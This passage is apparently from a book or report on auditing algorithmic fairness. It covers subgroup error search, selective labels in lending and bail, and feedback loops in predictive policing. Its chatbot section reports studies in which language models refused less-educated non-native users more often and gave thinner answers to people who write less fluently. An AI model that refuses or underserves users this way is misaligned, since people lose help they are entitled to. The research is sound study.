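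Software can search through recorded characteristics when nobody knows which ones matter. *FairTree* (Debelak, 2026) adapts a method from the study of educational tests. The program sorts the test cases by a characteristic such as age, subtracts the average error from each case's error, and adds up the results in order. If errors have nothing to do with age, the running total stays near zero. If the model underestimates older people, the total drifts away, and the point where it is furthest from zero shows where to split the group. The program can then repeat the search within each part. A second pass, on squared errors, looks for groups whose predictions are right on average but erratic. An essay-marking system might consistently give non-native speakers lower marks, or it might mark some of them accurately and others almost at random.

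This saves an auditor from choosing age bands beforehand, which matters because a badly chosen band can hide a small group. But the program can only split on characteristics it has been given, so it would not have found the chest drains until someone labelled them.

### Chatbot users who get worse answers

A chatbot's operator often doesn't know a user's education or first language, but either can affect how the user writes, which can affect the answer.

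In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) tested GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 on multiple-choice questions preceded by short invented user biographies. On a test built around common misconceptions, all three models were less accurate for users described as less educated or as non-native speakers of English. On science questions the effect varied, and GPT-4's drop was not statistically significant. Claude refused to answer less educated foreign users almost 11% of the time, compared with 3.61% when there was no biography. The models are now old, people rarely introduce themselves like this, and Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge that the biographies were caricatures and may have exaggerated the results.

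Newer studies vary the message itself. *MIRA* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reworded 60 low-risk health questions, on subjects such as vaccination and osteoporosis, in English and Chinese to make 4,320 prompts. Some prompts used medical terms and a clear structure, while others asked the same thing in vaguer, less technical language. Five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, answered every question. Two medically trained reviewers checked 230 of the answers and found no factual errors.

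The less technical questions consistently got answers that left out more of the key information and offered fewer concrete next steps, but an operator who tracked refusals and factual accuracy would have seen nothing wrong. Xu and colleagues marked answers down only for missing content, such as a risk threshold or when to see a doctor, and not for simple wording. Whether Chinese or English speakers fared worse depended on the model. Another AI model did most of the scoring, but its completeness scores exactly matched human scores in 83% of the checked answers and were never more than one point off on a five-point scale. Telling the models to keep the medical content constant while adapting the language reduced the loss for most of them, but by no more than about 8%.

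The group that loses can be the majority. *Script Gap* (Khullar, Desai and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 3,153 real WhatsApp messages to a maternal health charity in India. The models had to classify each message as an emergency, not an emergency, or too vague to tell. Many people type Indian languages in Roman letters, and more than 80% of the Hindi messages were written that way, but most tests of AI models use the native script.

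On a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms, the better models scored 1 to 8 points lower on messages in Roman letters. The largest gap for any model and language was 24 points. In a controlled test with the same medical questions in both scripts, scores dropped by 5.4 points on average, so the script itself caused at least part of the gap. A breakdown by language would have missed this, because it combines people who write the same language in different scripts.

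The four best models recognised about two-thirds of emergencies in either script. When messages were in Roman letters, the models labelled fewer emergencies as routine (15.3%, against 21.2% in native script) but more as too vague (19.4% against 11.9%). The share of routine questions labelled too vague rose from 12.8% in native script to 25.2% in Roman letters. Khullar and colleagues tried having GPT-4o convert the messages to native script before two of the models sorted them, which removed most of the gap between scripts.

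Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, looked at which features of non-native English matter. They had an AI model translate real Chinese requests for writing help into English at different levels of proficiency, then gave 5,000 of the translations to 34 models with freely available weights. They rated the requests from 1 to 4 on features including content, vocabulary, grammar and spelling. A one-point increase in the rating of a single feature was associated with an answer 0.04 to 0.14 points better on a five-point scale. A tenfold increase in model size was associated with a gain of 0.21 points, so the largest gain from a single feature was two-thirds as big.

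The models matched the quality of users' organisation and vocabulary, though they didn't copy their spelling mistakes. Someone who asks a chatbot for help because they write poorly in English may therefore get a weaker text than a fluent writer would. But some of the effect comes from a request's ideas rather than its language. "Content", which measures how fully a request develops its ideas, was among the strongest influences, and any assistant, human or not, will do worse with a thin request. The scoring was also rough, since the AI judge's ratings correlated at only 0.55 with those of human reviewers.

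### Equal accuracy, different treatment

Comparing a system's accuracy across groups can also miss a difference in how it treats them. In *Disparity Laundering*, Wang, Wang and Yang (2026) tested AI models on 120 real emergency department cases. The models assigned each case a triage level from 1, the most urgent, to 5. The researchers made copies of each case that differed only in the patient's race, so any consistent difference between the results for the copies had to come from that label.

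Wang and colleagues gave five models copies of the same cases with different race labels. Changing the label changed the triage level in 6.2% to 10.6% of decisions, depending on the model. Most of these changes made the Black patient's case more urgent. Llama, for example, rated the Black patient's case as more urgent 99 times and the white patient's 11 times. Group averages hid these differences. For each model, the average distance from the correct triage level differed between Black and white patients by no more than 0.034 of a level.

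The two results are compatible because an accuracy score counts rating a patient one level too high the same as rating a patient one level too low. Several of the models tended to rate cases as less urgent than they were, so moving some Black patients up could bring their average rating closer to the correct level.

Hospitals are starting to try teams of models that discuss a case before deciding, partly hoping that discussion will correct individual mistakes. Wang and colleagues built each team from five copies of the same model and connected them in four ways. In all 20 combinations of model and arrangement, the team gave Black patients more urgent triage than white patients with the same case. The average gap ranged from 0.019 to 0.069 of a triage level. A gap of 0.05 is like moving five in every hundred patients up one level.

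The direction is the opposite of what many readers will expect. Wang and colleagues argue that the models were responding to a label instead of to illness, though some readers may see the result as a welcome correction for past neglect. When staff are short, moving a patient up without a medical reason makes someone else wait, and unneeded tests and admissions carry risks for the patient who gets them.

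"Laundering" is a strong word for these results, because the individual models already had the bias and swapping the race label would have revealed it. Discussion did not reliably make the bias worse. The team's gap was at least as large as the gap in its members' first answers in 13 of the 20 combinations and smaller in the other seven, and with 120 cases some of that variation is probably noise. The study does show that agreement among copies of a model is not evidence of fairness, because the copies agree on a shared bias as readily as on a correct answer.

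Instructing the model to be fair when it made the final decision changed little. Deleting every mention of race from the material it read also changed little, because the triage levels proposed earlier in the discussion already reflected race. Asking each model to correct its own bias widened the gap in 17 of the 20 combinations. Removing race from the case before any model saw it brought the gap to zero, necessarily, because the copies were then identical, and accuracy barely changed. In practice, a patient's notes may still contain other clues to race.

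### What a gap between groups can prove

A system that performs differently across groups is not always unfair. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) show mathematically in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* that even the best possible model should be expected to perform differently across groups whose circumstances differ.

Suppose that in each of two groups of patients, A and B, 90% of those with clear symptoms of a disease have it, as do 30% of those with vague symptoms. The most accurate model that uses only symptoms will diagnose everyone with clear symptoms and nobody with vague ones. It will be wrong about 10% of patients with clear symptoms and 30% of those with vague ones. If 80% of group A have clear symptoms but only 20% of group B do, the error rate is 14% in group A and 26% in group B. The model treats patients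 with the same symptoms the same way, and no other model using the same information could do better for group B. A developer could equalise the error rates only by making the model less accurate for group A.

Pfohl and colleagues suggest adding an adjusted comparison to the ordinary one. The analyst reweights the whole population so that its mix of symptoms matches group B's, then compares its error rate with group B's. Here both would be 26%, so the mix of symptoms accounts for the entire gap.

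The adjustment can hide avoidable mistakes. A model that was wrong about 45% of vague cases, where 30% is achievable, would also show no gap after adjustment, although most of the avoidable mistakes would fall on group B. The adjustment also does not explain why group B's symptoms look vague. If doctors ask those patients fewer questions or order fewer tests, better information could reduce the errors, but training a model on the existing records will not provide that information.

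Equal performance across groups can also hide harm to one of them. The health-cost algorithm predicted spending about equally well for Black and white patients but underestimated how ill the Black patients were. Pfohl and colleagues show that equal performance can also mislead when the people in the data are not representative of those the system will be used on. If the sickest members of one group never reach the hospital, a model may perform equally well for both groups among the patients who do, but badly for the people who are missing. An analyst cannot detect this from the same records without knowing, or assuming, how people came to be in them.

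## Mistakes that are never recorded

Some people are missing from the records because the system turned them away. A lender finds out that it approved a bad loan when the payments stop, but it never finds out that it refused a good borrower, because someone who doesn't get the loan can't repay it. The same happens with bail, where a US judge decides whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. The court records whether defendants who go home skip a hearing or get arrested again, but a defendant in jail has no chance to show that they would have turned up to every hearing.

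In machine learning, a "label" is the outcome that a model predicts. Labels are selective when the outcome is known only for the people whom a decision let through. If a credit model flags risky applicants, its false negatives are people who receive loans and don't repay them, so these mistakes show up in the lender's accounts. The accounts don't record its false positives, the refused applicants who would have repaid, and the lender may never hear of them again if they don't appeal.

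Lakkaraju and colleagues described this problem in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), using bail as their main example. They pointed out that past human decisions determine which outcomes are recorded, so the people with recorded outcomes are not a random sample, and it is hard to tell whether a model would do better than the judges. Economists had studied incomplete data of this kind since at least the 1970s. Risk scores have made the problem a practical one for the courts. Over 60% of Americans live in places that use such scores for pretrial decisions, according to Liu, Raji and colleagues in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025). *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists other fields where researchers have encountered the problem, including medical testing, child welfare, hiring, and tax and financial audits.

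### Equal records, unequal treatment

Suppose 1,000 people from each of two groups apply for a loan, and 800 in each group would repay it.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Would repay | 800 | 800 |
| Approved | 800 | 300 |
| Approved and repaid | 720 (90% of 800) | 270 (90% of 300) |
| Refused but would have repaid | 80 | 530 |
| Share of good borrowers approved | 720 of 800 (90%) | 270 of 800 (34%) |

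The lender turned away 80 good borrowers from group A and 530 from group B, but its accounts show a 10% default rate in both groups, which looks like equal treatment.

The lender does know that it approved 80% of one group and 30% of the other. This impact ratio of 0.375 is far below the four-fifths threshold, so anyone who compared approval rates would question the gap. The lender could answer that group B's applicants are riskier. If only 300 of them would repay, the same 270 repayments would mean that it had approved 90% of the good borrowers in both groups. The lender's records cannot show whether this is true, because every entry would be the same either way.

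Let G be a person's group, D the decision (1 for accept, 0 for refuse) and Y the outcome (1 if the person would repay). The lender knows G and D for everyone but sees Y only when D = 1, so it can calculate only some fairness measures.

| Measure | Group A | Group B | Can the lender compute it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval rate ("demographic parity" if equal) | 80% | 30% | Yes |
| Repayment rate among the approved | 90% | 90% | Yes |
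| Share of good borrowers approved ("equality of opportunity") | 90% | 34% | No |
| Share of decisions that were right ("accuracy parity") | 84% | 44% | No |
| Share of applicants who would repay ("qualification parity") | 80% | 80% | No |

A decision is right if the lender approves someone who would repay or refuses someone who wouldn't. For group B, 270 plus 170 decisions are right, or 440 out of 1,000.

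Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) prove in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* that when any of the last three measures is calculated only for accepted people, a gap of zero does not guarantee a gap of zero overall. The problem is worst for equality of opportunity, which compares P(D = 1 | Y = 1, G), the chance that a good borrower gets approved, across groups. Among accepted people that chance is 100% in every group, so the gap is always zero however the lender behaves. Valdrighi and colleagues add that a system trained to shrink the gap among accepted people can do so by changing whom it accepts. The lender in the example could have got its matching 90% repayment rates by holding group B to a much stricter standard.

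### Accuracy on the accepted

Testing a model only on accepted cases also tends to make it look more accurate than it is. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) could measure this error because the online lender Monedo had approved some loans at random. In a simulation, testing on accepted applicants suggested that about 1.4% of the loans a model approved would go bad, but about 21% did when the model chose among new applicants. On Monedo's real data the errors were smaller but still serious. The estimated AUC, the ranking score used for the X-ray models, was typically off by 0.12, and the estimated default rate by 3.6 percentage points.

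The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be appropriately accurate, but Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026) warn in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* that accuracy measured only from observed outcomes may be overstated where it matters most, for example if the people denied bail would not have reoffended.

Regular retraining can reinforce a bad rule instead of correcting it. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) gives an example. Every loan applicant would repay, and they differ in one feature, x, which is 1 for 10% of them and −1 for the rest. The model multiplies x by a single weight and accepts anyone whose result is zero or more, so with any positive weight it accepts only the 10%. All of them repay, so the lender records no defaults while refusing nine out of ten good borrowers.

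Retraining on those repayments pushes the weight up. At a weight of 1, the model gives accepted applicants a 73% chance of repaying. At 3, it gives them 95%, which fits the record better, but the same change lowers the predicted chance for everyone else from 27% to 5%. Retraining keeps raising the weight to the largest value allowed, so the model becomes more certain about people on whom it has no data. If the data had included everyone's outcomes, retraining would have set the weight to zero and the model would have accepted every applicant.

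This is deliberately a worst case. The model has only one adjustable number, so raising its score for one kind of applicant lowers its score for the other. A more flexible model could raise one score without lowering the other, but it would still have no repayment data from refused applicants to correct a low score.

### Accepting some people at random

The simplest remedy is to accept a random sample of the people whom the rule would refuse and record what happens. If the lender in the example approved 100 of the 700 people it refused in group B, about 76 would repay. It could then estimate, allowing for sampling error, that it had been approving between 31% and 36% of the group's good borrowers. If its defence were true and only 300 people in the group would repay, about four of the 100 would. Provided that the sample was truly random, a hundred loans would be enough to show whether the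 defence was true, and the lender would need no theory about why it had refused anyone.

The price in this case is about 24 bad loans. *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019) reports real data from a German lender that granted 1,967 small loans without scoring the applicants. Those loans defaulted 1.7 times as often as loans it had approved in the usual way. A default also hurts the borrower.

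Random release from jail is harder to defend because a released defendant may hurt a stranger. But defendants awaiting trial are legally innocent, and a court that never tests its decisions to refuse release is jailing some of them on an unchecked belief.

Employers could run a milder version by interviewing some candidates partly to learn about them. *Hiring as Exploration* (2024) studies résumé-screening software built on this idea. The paper's data came from a firm's past decisions rather than an experiment, so the evaluation had the same problem. The firm had not interviewed some of the candidates the software would have picked, so nobody knew how they would have done.

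### Comparing lenient and strict judges

Courts already assign cases to judges almost at random when they use a rota. If a lenient judge and a strict one get similar defendants, the lenient judge's records include outcomes for people the strict one would have jailed.

Lakkaraju and colleagues use differences in leniency between judges in a method they call contraction. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants and a stricter judge releases 70 of 100. The analyst takes the lenient judge's 90, removes the 20 that a model rates as riskiest, and counts how many of the remaining 70 skipped court or reoffended. These outcomes are all on record, so the analyst can compare them with the outcomes of the 70 defendants the stricter judge released. Contraction cannot test a policy of releasing more people than the most lenient judge did, although reformers often want to know what such a policy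 would do.

Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2022), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, estimated what share of all defendants, including those in jail, would miss court or be rearrested if released. They used 595,186 New York City cases heard by 268 judges between 2008 and 2013. For each judge and each race, they plotted the share of released defendants who missed court or were rearrested against the share of defendants released. Misconduct tended to rise with leniency, because lenient judges release riskier people. Extending the line to a release rate of 100% gave estimates of 34.6% for white defendants and 43.6% for Black defendants.

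With those two averages, Arnold and colleagues could adjust for the missing outcomes. Among cases from the same court and period, judges released white defendants 6.8 percentage points more often than Black defendants. Between defendants with the same potential for misconduct, the gap was 4.2 points. This was the most cautious estimate, and other ways of drawing the line gave 5.4 points. The 6.8-point gap therefore overstated the unequal treatment, whereas the default rates in the lending example hid it completely.

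The method depends on judges getting comparable cases and affecting misconduct only through the decision to release. It also assumes that the line continues as drawn beyond the most lenient judge. To test this last assumption, Arnold and colleagues repeated the exercise with predicted misconduct, which they could calculate for every defendant. The extended line came close to the true average. A harder problem is that rearrest depends partly on where police patrol. They acknowledge this and measure only what the bail decision adds.

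The same approach works on software. In *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull estimated that a machine-learning model given no information about race would recommend release 8 percentage points more often for white defendants than for Black defendants with the same misconduct potential. In a later paper, *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data* (2024), they examined a simpler risk score trained only on released defendants. Correcting for the missing outcomes cut the score's average squared error by about 12.5% but hardly changed the racial gap in scores. Recovering missing outcomes can therefore be necessary to measure a disparity but not enough to fix it. In this case, the gap came from inputs such as prior felony convictions, which were more common among Black defendants than among white defendants with the same misconduct potential. Adjusting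 the inputs removed the gap with little loss of accuracy.

### Estimating the missing outcomes

Where there is no lottery or rota, analysts can predict what refused people would have done. Lenders call this reject inference. Most versions assume that outcomes are "missing at random", meaning that among applicants who look the same on file, those accepted and those refused are equally likely to repay. The assumption fails if a loan officer turned someone down because of a court judgment that the model's data don't include.

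De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova argue in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* that standard corrections often fail even when the file contains everything relevant. Reweighting, for example, counts accepted applicants more heavily if they resemble refused ones. This can't work for a kind of applicant the lender never accepts, because there are no similar accepted applicants to count more heavily.

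Kozodoi and colleagues compared nine ways of using refused applicants to train a credit model, and tested the resulting models on loans that Monedo had approved at random. Five of the nine did worse on average than ignoring refused applicants. Treating them all as defaulters did worst, and 31.4% of the loans the resulting model approved ended in default, compared with 23.9% when refused applicants were ignored. The researchers' own method, which assigns predicted outcomes to a selected subset of refused applicants, did best. It lowered the default rate to 22.1%, which they call a modest gain.

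They had more success with testing. Their method starts from a rough estimate of each refused applicant's risk, such as the current model's score, draws possible outcomes from those risks many times, and averages the results. It cut the typical error in the AUC from 0.12 to 0.01. But they could measure this only because Monedo had paid for the random loans. A lender without such a sample can estimate the missing outcomes just as easily but has no good way to check the estimates.

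Errors in the estimates also do most damage to the group that gets refused most. Valdrighi and colleagues show that the estimated gap in the share of people who would repay equals

true gap + (r₁e₁ − r₀e₀)

where r is the share of a group that the lender refuses and e is the average error in the predictions for those refused. Suppose a model predicts that 40% of refused applicants would have repaid. In the lending example that is exactly right for group A, where 80 of the 200 would have. In group B the true figure is 530 of 700, or 76%, so e is about −0.36, and r is 0.7. The lender would conclude that 55% of group B's applicants were good risks instead of 80%, and would see a 25-point difference between two groups that are in fact equally reliable. It would also believe that it had approved 49% of B's good borrowers, when the true figure is 34%.

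### Reporting a range

An analyst who doesn't trust any single estimate can report every value that fits the records. The lender approved between 78% and 100% of A's good borrowers and between 28% and 100% of B's, depending on how many of the refused applicants, from all to none, would have repaid. These ranges overlap, so they don't establish that the lender treated the groups differently.

Narrowing these ranges requires an assumption. *Hidden Tails* (Mansouri, 2026) limits how far the odds of an outcome can differ between observed and missing cases that look alike on file. Accepted borrowers in the example repay at odds of 9 to 1. If applicants within each group look alike on file, and the odds for refused applicants can differ from those for accepted ones by a factor of up to 15, the ranges become 78% to 91% for A and 28% to 51% for B. These ranges no longer overlap, so the gap between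 the groups is real if the assumption holds. With a factor of 3, A's range would be 79% to 83%, which misses the true value of 90%. Analysts can't determine the right factor from the records, so they have to justify it on other grounds.

The choice of assumptions can change what an audit concludes. Using data from a large Australian bank, Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022) found in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* that varying such assumptions meaningfully changed how credit scores compared across groups.

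It may even be impossible to tell which of two models is more accurate. In a case adapted from Mansouri, outcomes are recorded for a quarter of people, half of them "yes" and half "no". A model that always predicts "yes" and one that always predicts "no" are each right for half of the recorded outcomes. If every missing outcome is "no", the second model is right for 87.5% of all people and the first for 12.5%. If every missing outcome is "yes", these figures are reversed. More records of the same kind would not show which model is more accurate.

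Analysts can still use ranges to make a decision. Liu, Molinari and Velez prove that in some cases an analyst can construct a replacement rule that is more accurate for both groups, and whose acceptance rates are at least as equal, whatever the missing outcomes are. They have not yet published applications to real data.

Recovering a few well-chosen outcomes also helps. Mansouri hid some known loan repayments and then restored about 16% of them, starting with those that would most narrow the range for a model's largest errors. This removed a median of 61% of the uncertainty, compared with 16% when the cases were chosen at random. The method suits a hospital that can trace patients who went elsewhere for treatment, but not a lender whose refused applicants never got a loan from anyone, because they have no repayment record.

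## Predictions that shape the data used to check them

When a lender refuses an applicant, it never learns whether that person would have repaid. A system that makes decisions month after month can also change who appears in its data. In a feedback loop, a system's decisions change the data later used to train or judge it. Harm can grow through such a loop in two ways while measured performance stays steady or improves. People whom a system serves badly may stop using it, which removes their bad experiences from the average. Or police officers and fraud inspectors may go where a system sends them and find cases there, which then seem to confirm its predictions.

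### Users who leave

Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, modelled the first of these loops. In each round, a group's error rate determines how many of its members come back:

users next round = users now × share who stay + new arrivals

The share of users who stay falls as errors rise. The developer then retrains the model on the remaining users to minimize average error. A small group barely affects that average, so the model serves it worse, more of its members leave, and the next version is trained on even less data about them.

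The average error rate can fall even without retraining. Suppose a speech recogniser has 900 users in group A, for whom it gets 5% of requests wrong, and 100 in group B, for whom it gets 20% wrong. Each round, each group loses a share of its users equal to its error rate, and nobody joins.

| Round | Users in A | Users in B | B's share of users | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 900 | 100 | 10.0% | 6.5% |
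| 1 | 855 | 80 | 8.6% | 6.3% |
| 3 | 772 | 51 | 6.2% | 5.9% |
| 5 | 696 | 33 | 4.5% | 5.7% |

The model did not change, and it was as bad for the last group B user as for the first. The average error fell because two-thirds of group B stopped using it.

The company would probably notice that it had lost 27% of its users, but new arrivals can hide most of the loss. If 45 people from A and five from B joined in each round, A would stay at 900 while B shrank towards 25. The total number of users would fall by only 7.5% in the long run, and the average error would settle at 5.4%.

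Retraining can also create a gap between groups where there was none. Hashimoto and colleagues simulated two groups of equal size for whom a model was about equally accurate at first. Random variation left slightly less data from one group, and retraining favoured the other, which supplied almost all the data by round 500.

A simpler case shows why a fair start may not last. Suppose a service has to pick one number for everybody. Half the users want 1, half want −1, and their dissatisfaction is the squared distance between the number picked and the one they wanted. Picking 0 gives the lowest average dissatisfaction and treats both groups alike. If the first group happens to make up 51% of users, the best choice moves to 0.02, and the second group leaves a little faster. Suppose also that each group gains the same number of new users every round, and that users leave according to the paper's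 rule, under which 37% stay when the groups are balanced. Each round then makes a small imbalance about 10% larger.

To find out how people react to worse service, the researchers trained ten autocomplete systems on tweets, varying the training method and the share of tweets in African-American English. They asked 1,000 online workers to retype ten tweets each, in either African-American or standard American English, and to say whether they would keep using the system. They used these answers in their model because a live experiment would have been too expensive. The evidence that people would leave is fairly weak, because the workers were answering a hypothetical question about a dialect they had been assigned and may not have spoken.

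The proposed remedy is distributionally robust optimisation. During training, it ignores examples with errors below a threshold and squares the amount by which each remaining error exceeds it, so people with large errors influence the model more than their share of the data would suggest. The developer does not need to know who belongs to which group, only the approximate size of the smallest group to protect. In the autocomplete study, the method raised the share of minority-dialect users who would stay from 0.7 to 0.85, and their median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5, while other users fared slightly worse.

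The method's main weakness is that it cannot distinguish a badly served minority from mislabelled or malicious data, because both produce large errors. Hashimoto and colleagues pointed this out and advised against using the method for loans, criminal justice or admissions, where the people it protects may not be the groups known to suffer discrimination. Zhai and colleagues found in 2021 that outliers made this kind of training unstable and often ineffective, and proposed discarding the examples with the largest errors. That helps with bad data but could also discard some of the minority. Most current methods instead need at least a rough idea of who is in the group, and so lose the original method's main attraction, which was that it didn't need this information.

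As a group shrinks, proving that the system treats it worse also becomes harder. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) describes a "no-power zone", where a group is too small for the data to rule out that a system is fair. Suppose the error rates were 5% for A and 10% for B, with one decision per user. With 900 users in A and 100 in B, the z-test gives 2.1, just above the usual threshold for statistical significance. With 696 and 33 users, it gives 1.3, which is below the threshold.

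### Finding cases where the inspectors go

A benefits office can check 1,000 claims a month from two districts of equal size, and 5% of the claims in each are fraudulent. Its software, trained on old case files, sends 900 of the checks to the first district and 100 to the second. Inspectors find 45 frauds in the first and five in the second. Judged by these counts alone, the first district appears to have nine times as much fraud, as the software predicted, and retraining the software on those cases will reproduce the error.

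An analyst who divided the number of cases by the number of checks would find a rate of 5% in both districts. But most such software also picks the most suspicious claims within each district, so the rates describe only those claims. In what became the childcare benefits scandal, the Dutch tax authority used a risk model to choose which claims to check.

Predictive policing, which uses past crime data to decide where to send patrols, is the most studied example of this loop. PredPol, later renamed Geolitica, became the most widely used software of this kind in the US, according to the R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing*. It divided a city into boxes about 500 feet across and gave officers a list of the riskiest ones for each shift. Its developers adapted a model of earthquake aftershocks, in which the predicted rate of crime in box r at time t is

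λᵣ(t) = μᵣ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

Here μᵣ is the box's long-run rate, and the sum covers earlier recorded crimes at times tᵢ. Each crime raises the prediction by an amount that depends on θ and ω, and ω also sets how quickly the effect fades. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) describes a flaw in the comparison with earthquakes, quoting Haskins's remark that with earthquakes "you have seismographs everywhere". Police patrols are not everywhere, and some crimes are recorded only if an officer sees them.

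### The urn model

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) reduces the problem to one officer, two neighbourhoods and an urn of coloured balls. Red balls stand for recorded crimes in neighbourhood A and black balls for those in B. Each morning the software draws a ball, sends the officer to the matching neighbourhood and puts the ball back. If the officer finds a crime, the software adds another ball of the same colour.

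Under the model's generous assumptions, the officer finds crime at its true rate in both places and has no prejudice about either. At first, the data include only what the officer finds. Ensign and colleagues count policing as effective if each neighbourhood gets patrols in proportion to its crime.

If crime is equally common in both places, the software never detects this. When the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every long-run split of patrols is equally likely, from nearly all in A to nearly all in B. When it starts with 609 and 379 balls, the numbers of past incidents in two Oakland districts, the first district keeps getting about 62% of patrols however long the process runs. The early records determine the split, and later patrols only seem to confirm it.

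If the rates differ, the outcome is worse. Suppose a patrol finds crime 10% of the time in A and 11% of the time in B, so B should get about 52% of patrols. The chance that the next new ball is black is

11b / (10a + 11b)

where a and b are the numbers of red and black balls. When the urn is half black, this is 52.4%. When it is 90% black, it is 90.8%. New balls are always a little blacker than the urn, so the share of patrols going to B rises until, in the limit, B gets all of them.

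Meanwhile, the share of patrols that find a crime rises from 10.5% to 11%. A police chief who watched that figure would think the software was improving slightly, even though A has nearly as much crime as B and is losing its patrols.

This result describes the very long run, but the paper does not say how long that is. If the urn starts evenly split and keeps every ball, b has to grow about 30 billion-fold before B gets 90% of patrols. A loop can move much faster when the crime rates differ more or the software discards old incidents. In a simulation with Oakland data, Ensign and colleagues gave every ball a 1% chance of disappearing after each round. The two busiest districts had an estimated 3.69 and 2.82 drug incidents a day, so the first should have got 56.7% of patrols. Within 1,000 simulated days, it was getting almost all of them.

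Real police data also include crimes that residents report, whether or not an officer is nearby. Ensign and colleagues added these reports to the model and found that they reduce the distortion but don't remove it. If reports and patrol findings have equal weight, their formula gives the busier Oakland district 59.9% of patrols, fairly close to the correct 56.7%. In the 10% and 11% example, B would get 53.6%, compared with a correct share of 52.4%. The runaway result therefore depends heavily on the assumption that nearly all the data come from patrols.

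The model's assumption that residents report crime at its true rate everywhere also matters. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation by Akpinar and colleagues that used survey data from Bogotá on how often victims go to the police. Districts where victims were less likely to report crime got fewer predicted hotspots than their true crime rates warranted. Relying on residents' reports can therefore replace over-policing in some places with neglect in others.

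### The Oakland simulation

The Oakland figures came from *To predict and serve?* (Lum and Isaac, 2016). Lum and Isaac wanted to compare police records with a measure of crime that did not depend on the police. They chose drug offences because a national health survey asks people about drug use. They applied the survey's results to a simulated population with Oakland's demographics to estimate how many drug users lived in each part of the city.

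Estimated drug use was fairly even, apart from differences in population density, but two largely non-white, low-income areas had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the areas outside them. Lum and Isaac then ran PredPol's published algorithm on the police records for every day of 2011. It would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although estimated drug use was similar for both groups.

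That comparison showed that the software would reproduce a bias already in the records, but it did not include a feedback loop. Lum and Isaac then simulated one by assuming that officers would find 20% more crime wherever the software sent them, and adding those crimes to the next day's data. The gap in predicted crime between targeted areas and others widened. Because the 20% was assumed, the simulation is not evidence that officers do find more crime in targeted areas.

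Critics objected that PredPol uses crime reports rather than arrests, that it doesn't predict drug crime, and that people don't always take drugs at home. In the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, Lum replied that the Oakland data included reports that led to no arrest, and that about 65% of the incidents involved possession, which is more likely than dealing to happen near home. Lum's answer on drug crime was that the argument applied to any model trained on uncorrected police records. That is true of the bias in the records, but the size of the feedback loop depends on the crime, because officers discover most drug possession themselves, whereas victims usually report burglaries.

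Feedback can produce hotspots even where crime has no pattern. Semsar and colleagues review an experiment in which Chapman and colleagues ran PredPol's algorithm on invented crimes scattered at random. Clear hotspots had formed after 48 simulated days, but none formed with the feedback switched off. Semsar and colleagues point out that only ten areas received patrols, so the shortage of officers may have caused the hotspots as much as the algorithm did.

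### What happened in real deployments

Police departments judged PredPol largely by recorded crime. The R Street Institute reports that after a 2013 trial in two zones of Atlanta, recorded crime fell by 8% and 9% in those zones and rose in the zones without the software. The department then extended PredPol to the whole city. Figures like these cannot show whom the extra patrols stopped or arrested.

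Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler's *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* reports a randomised trial in three Los Angeles police divisions between 2011 and 2013. Each day, officers received a map of 20 boxes drawn up by either the algorithm or a human analyst, chosen at random. The racial make-up of those arrested did not differ significantly between algorithm days and analyst days. Arrests inside the boxes were about twice as common on algorithm days, but so was crime, and arrests per crime were no higher.

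This is good evidence that switching from analysts to the algorithm did not quickly change who got arrested, but it is weaker evidence about feedback loops. Analysts and the algorithm both drew on the same growing record of crime, so a slow distortion of that record could have affected the results on both kinds of day. The comparison also could not reveal a bias that analysts and the algorithm shared. The algorithm predicted burglary and car crime, which victims mostly report, and Brantingham and colleagues warn that the result may not hold for offences where officers have more discretion. Brantingham and Mohler also co-founded PredPol.

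*Algorithmic Policing* (Jabri, 2021) studied a US jurisdiction of more than a million people where police routinely used PredPol. In November 2019, the police added two kinds of burglary to the crimes PredPol predicted, which changed the boxes on officers' maps. The software kept calculating the old boxes in the background, so Jabri could compare boxes officers saw with similar ones they would have seen without the change.

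Patrols reduced serious property and violent crime by about three incidents per 1,000 boxes, with no sign that crime moved to neighboring areas. But arrests of white people for serious violent crimes fell, with no comparable fall for Black people, and there was weaker evidence that arrests of Black people in traffic incidents rose. A department that counted only serious crimes would have judged the patrols a success and missed the widening racial gap in arrests.

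More recent evidence is mixed. Semsar and colleagues simulated 300 days of policing in Baltimore, where police began using predictive models around 2018. They also simulated the older method of sending officers to places with the most past crime, which many studies of predictive policing leave out. Both methods produced feedback loops. PredPol's algorithm was fairer and more accurate than the older method on average over the 300 days, but its bias grew faster, so it could do worse over a longer period. In some versions, the bias led to over-policing of white neighbourhoods.

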